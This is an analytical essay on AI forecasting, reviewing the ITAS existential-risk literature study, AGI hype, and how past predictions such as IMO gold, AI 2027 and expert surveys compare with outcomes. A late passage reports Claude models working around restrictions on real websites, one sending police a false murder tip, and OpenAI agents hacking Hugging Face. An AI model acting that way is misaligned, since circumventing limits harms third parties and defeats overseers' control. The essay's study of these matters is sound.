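Bareis and colleagues chose the two databases because they expected indexed journals to hold authors to high standards of argument. They also note that blogs, books and other publications without peer review dominate the debate. They acknowledge that the databases don't cover every scientific view, and suggest that critics of the existential-risk literature publish elsewhere. Its defenders may too, and if their better arguments appeared outside the databases, the review makes the case for concern look weaker than it is. The lack of work from the humanities and social sciences may also partly result from where the reviewers looked.

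The restriction is also relevant to Sand's question of whose hopes and fears researchers are studying. The authors in the corpus are mostly computer scientists and engineers, with some analytic philosophers. The review is good evidence of what such people could publish about AI in indexed outlets up to September 2024. It is weaker evidence of what they privately expected, and very weak evidence of what anyone else expected.

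Lösch and colleagues distinguish between how pictures of the future express a society and how they affect it, and they want researchers to study both. The AI review deals with expression but repeatedly makes claims about effects. For example, the reviewers write that numerical forecasts inspire trust and create pressure to act, but they did not study the forecasts' readers.

Their introduction does give some examples of political influence. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. The warning came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation that had collected signatures from experts and public figures. The speech shows that the warning reached a powerful politician, but not that the journal papers or their probabilities did, or that the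 Commission acted differently as a result. To follow the warning into practice, as Lösch recommends, researchers would have to ask the people who drafted the speech why they included it and what officials did afterwards.

The review is part of ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* project, which ran from 2024 to 2025 with funding from the German research ministry. The researchers planned to follow the literature study with a Delphi survey, in which experts usually answer questions in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. They then planned to interview experts to help evaluate the results and relate them to Germany. As of July 2026, the project's publication list included the review, several talks and some earlier articles, but no results from the Delphi survey.

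Such results could show what experts expect when asked directly, and whether they widely share the papers' assumptions. They would also answer Schneider's question about who finds a vision plausible, but only for experts, not the general public. They could not show whether the experts are right.

### AGI dates and funding rounds

The review's corpus leaves out most of what the heads of AI companies say in interviews and blog posts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) concentrates on such statements. Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and soon fades. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so hardly anyone can check them now, and they continue to attract money and attention. Belsunces Gonçalves describes nine kinds of uncertainty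 about AGI, including what the term means, when AGI will arrive and how it will make money, and argues that venture capitalists profit from this vagueness.

Belsunces Gonçalves claims that the shifting dates for AGI "often reflect funding cycles, competitive pressures, and the need to maintain leadership". If this is correct, we can learn much more from the dates about the AI industry than about AGI. The claim follows a list of forecasts. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and a month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic named 2026 as the earliest possible date. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves cites no source for the link with funding and does not compare the dates with funding rounds.

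The list is weak evidence even that the dates shifted. It gives only one date for each person, and the forecasts are not all about the same thing, since Altman was writing about superintelligence and Legg about AGI. The dates are also fairly close together. Two or three thousand days after September 2024, when Altman wrote, is 2030 or 2032, so all four forecast dates fall between 2026 and 2032, even though Legg made his forecast 13 years before Altman.

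To test the link, a researcher could collect each company head's predicted dates over several years and check whether they move closer before funding rounds. The researcher would also need forecasts by people with no financial stake for comparison, because new technical results could shift everyone's dates. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions two large investments in OpenAI, a 10-billion-dollar partnership with Microsoft in January 2023 and a funding round of up to 40 billion dollars in April 2025. Altman asserted that OpenAI knew how to build AGI in January 2025, three months before the later round. A wish to impress investors would explain the timing, but so would recent progress in the laboratory, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

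Better evidence of financial influence comes from press reports, cited in the paper, that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as a system that generates at least 100 billion dollars in profits. This definition reveals a good deal about what AGI meant to the two companies as business partners, but nothing about why their leaders name particular years.

Belsunces Gonçalves draws mainly on the sociologist Jens Beckert's idea of fictional expectations, which people rely on in economic decisions when they can't know what will happen, and does not use Luhmann, Grunwald or Lösch. The paper's conclusions resemble those of Bareis and colleagues, but the agreement is not independent confirmation, because both papers borrow Brock's "wishful worries" and draw on the critique of AGI by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites earlier work by Bareis on the hype around ChatGPT.

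Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that an open letter calling for a pause in AI training appeared six days after Altman's Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, but dates the letter 22 March, nearly two months before the hearing. This mistake undermines the paper's account of how the two events set off a wave of media coverage.

A larger problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves at first describes the feasibility of AGI as controversial, but later calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". Like the verdict of "wishful worries", this claim brings a judgement about the future into a study of present statements without a separate assessment to support it. Lösch also warns against treating visions merely as the strategic instruments of particular actors, because researchers should find out what role visions play. For forecast dates for AGI, that would mean asking investors whether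 a date had ever changed their decision.

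## What comparing AI forecasts with later events shows

In May 2017 ITAS hosted a conference on what people had once expected of the year 2000. Lösch writes in *Wie nimmt das ITAS Zukunft in den Blick* ("How ITAS Looks at the Future") that looking back at old forecasts is unusual at the institute, which mostly studies current ideas about early-stage technologies. He adds that historians can know how a past future turned out, but for technology assessment the future present always stays uncertain, however thoroughly researchers study present futures.

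This holds for dates still to come. But the dates of some AI forecasts have passed, so anyone can compare those forecasts with what happened, as the historians did for the year 2000. If the strong reading of Grunwald's argument were right, forecasters should do no better than people who guess.

### A gold medal in mathematics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and experts in fields such as AI. Participants forecast the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had put the probability of this outcome at 2.3 percent and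 experts at 8.6 percent.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results that month. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model had worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Wilkins (2025), in *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, reports that some mathematicians were cautious because the companies had disclosed little about how the models worked.

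The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. It is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 for the experts. The worst possible score is 1, and an uninformed guess of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

These scores are terrible, but an event with a true probability of 2.3 percent does happen about once in 43 tries. Bad luck is a less likely explanation once the other three AI questions are included, because language models also did much better than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given an average of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent. The four misses are not independent, though, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all of them wrong.

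The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 to 4.50 dollars a kilogram by 2024, but it cost 7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

When the institute did its analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. On these, superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individually they did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it still did not clearly beat the trend-based forecast.

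Grunwald would be right to find this humbling for forecasters. But it also counts against his unqualified remark that trend extrapolations give no knowledge of future presents, because continuing a trend worked better here than most people's judgement. The 2.3 percent figure remains good evidence of what superforecasters expected in 2022. The events of 2025 showed that this expectation was badly off, which nobody could have established in 2022 by interpreting the figure.

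### Predictions for 2025

Forecasters did better over a shorter period. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The table gives some results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
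| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological advancement the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

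The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had meanwhile raised the starting value to 24 percent. Even so, the median forecasts for all four tests in the table were far closer to the results than the starting values were, so the respondents evidently anticipated some of the change by the end of 2025.

Two of the misses bear on what forecasts reveal about forecasters. Three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and the group expected public concern to rise much more than it did. Perhaps they assumed that other people would come to share their worries. Epoch AI also considers a more mundane explanation, that respondents did not think hard about this question and chose a round number. The same people greatly underestimated revenue, although Epoch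 AI describes them as probably more optimistic about rapid progress than almost anyone else. A reader who dismissed their revenue forecast as hype and lowered it would have made it less accurate.

### The authors of AI 2027 grade themselves

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies fully automate programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027. It includes many predictions that anyone could check along the way. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

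OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the scenario's 18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, well short of the predicted 85. AI also sped up AI research less than the scenario had supposed. Part of that gap arose because the authors came to think they had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

The figure of 65 percent depends on the method of averaging. Because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, the forecasters combined predictions on the same subject before averaging. Averaging all 15 separately gives 75 percent. The forecasters also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario, so they reported two results for the length of programming tasks that AI could handle. It grew at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the faulty curve, and at 1.04 times when measured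 against a curve from the model they had meant to use.

The AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026 and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent. Progress may have sped up, but the group had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. The group concedes that a predicted Chinese effort to consolidate the country's AI projects had apparently not happened. Its largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, and it wonders whether it picked the wrong measure. It may have, but forecasters who grade themselves are more likely to doubt a measure when the result is unfavorable.

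The scenario's main events lie in 2027, so these grades cover only the period leading up to them. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026 (2026)* notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming moves from late 2029 to mid-2028. In Luhmann's terms, the two forecasters treat their expectations cognitively, since they revise them when events disappoint them. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the dates are only meant to alarm people, though it doesn't make the latest date correct.

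### Dates that depend on the question

Forecasts of human-level AI cannot yet be checked against an outcome, so one can only compare them with each other. The longest series comes from three surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports the answers 352 researchers gave in 2016. A second survey followed in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023.

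Respondents to each survey estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which the researchers call full automation of labour. The table gives the years by which the combined estimates reached a probability of 50 percent.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
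|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The expected date for AI to do every task hardly moved in six years and then moved 13 years closer in one. New evidence is an obvious explanation, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the second and third surveys. The third survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. The results for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, fit the new-evidence explanation less well. Their expected dates moved only one year closer on average, and 11 moved further away, although most of these tasks were less than ten years off and had less room to move. The 13-year jump may partly reflect the excitement of 2023, and the survey cannot separate this from what researchers had learned.

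The difference between the columns appears within each survey, so new evidence can't explain it. In 2023 the difference was 69 years. Anyone who thinks machines can do every task should presumably think they can do every job. But the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the set about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the set about labour began with particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver. Respondents may also have imagined employers actually replacing their workers, although the instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption.

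The forecasts even depended on how respondents were asked for a probability. Those who named the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of existing gave a combined forecast of 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities for fixed years.

These gaps are evidence about the present, as Grunwald's approach would suggest, but they also pose a problem for it. If the wording of a question can move the answer by decades, it's unclear which answer expresses what AI researchers expected in 2023. Many of them may have had no definite expectation until they were asked. The same caution applies to the papers in the ITAS review that cite 2061 as the experts' date. They could have cited a date in the 2130s from the same survey, which would have given readers a very different idea of expert opinion.

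Such a difference is easy to explain incorrectly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a later review from the RAND research organisation, states that the estimate for full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the later date, but it contradicts the wording of the question. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

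### AGI dates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, so it can follow the same people from one survey to the next. Changes in those people's answers can't result from a change in who responds. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers the panel gave in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms very good professionals (the 90th percentile) on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

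The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. News reports tend to omit this condition. The experts' answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, half of the 80 percent chance that it happens before 2100.

The panel's agreement will decide the question, which makes the forecast easier to score. But it also means that the panellists are predicting what a group of people will later say about AI. One question in the 2022 tournament takes a stranger approach to the same problem, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent.

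Forecasts on more concrete questions can be checked sooner. The panel also forecast the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to what both groups had forecast for the end of the year.

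Sarma and colleagues find that predicted AGI dates have moved closer across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. They advise governments to prepare for a range of scenarios rather than rely on one date. This advice is close to Grunwald's scenario-based mode and assumes that some futures are better founded than others.

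### The critics' expectations

The ITAS reviewers who called uncontrollable AI a "wishful worry" also had expectations about the future, which relied on Thorstad's argument against explosive growth in machine intelligence. This kind of argument includes no probability or date, so it can't be given a Brier score, but measurements can show whether progress has slowed so far.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, up from about an hour in March 2025. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, though the comparison is rough because METR has since introduced harder tasks. METR put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Forecasts of a slowdown by 2026 were wrong, at least for the largely software-related tasks that METR measures.

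Thorstad's argument concerns whether explosive growth can last, which a curve ending in November 2026 cannot settle. Progress can also stay fast despite the declining research productivity that Thorstad cites, as long as companies keep adding chips and staff. How much AI speeds up its own development matters more for the argument. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast at programming, though the project suspects they overestimated. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR considered this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

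The reviewers also treated loss of control as speculation that nobody can prove or disprove. Some of what it would involve has since become observable. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) also mentions an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

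None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction, or how likely that is. Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal, the false tip ended up as spam, and the company could still cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Getting around a restriction to finish a task is very different from resisting every attempt to shut a system down. To cause extinction, a system would also need the means to do harm on an enormous scale, and people would have to fail to stop it. The incidents are evidence about whether AI systems stay within the limits people set for them, an earlier step that researchers can study without knowing how the later ones would go.

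The incidents happened long after the reviewers searched for papers in September 2024. They do not undermine the reviewers' criticism of those papers, but they weaken the verdict that loss of control is merely a wishful worry.

### Forecasts that resist scoring

Accuracy on short-term questions is little help in judging long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of extinction by 2100, so the results do not favour either the more worried or the less worried forecasters. The next batch of questions is not due to be resolved until 2030. Nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true, so any record will cover only years in which humanity survived and will always be biased towards those who gave low probabilities.

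Many published forecasts also lack probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, this 48 percent hit rate is hard to judge, because it depends on how daring the predictions were.

A forecast can also affect its own outcome. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow AI development, superintelligence might not arrive by the forecast date because readers had believed the scenario. The forecasters specified in August 2026 that their forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Grunwald wants technology assessors to make this kind of if/then statement. The condition protects the forecasters from blame for a slowdown they may have helped to cause, but if a slowdown comes, anyone scoring their dates would have to estimate how fast AI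 would have progressed without it, rather than simply wait for the dates to pass.
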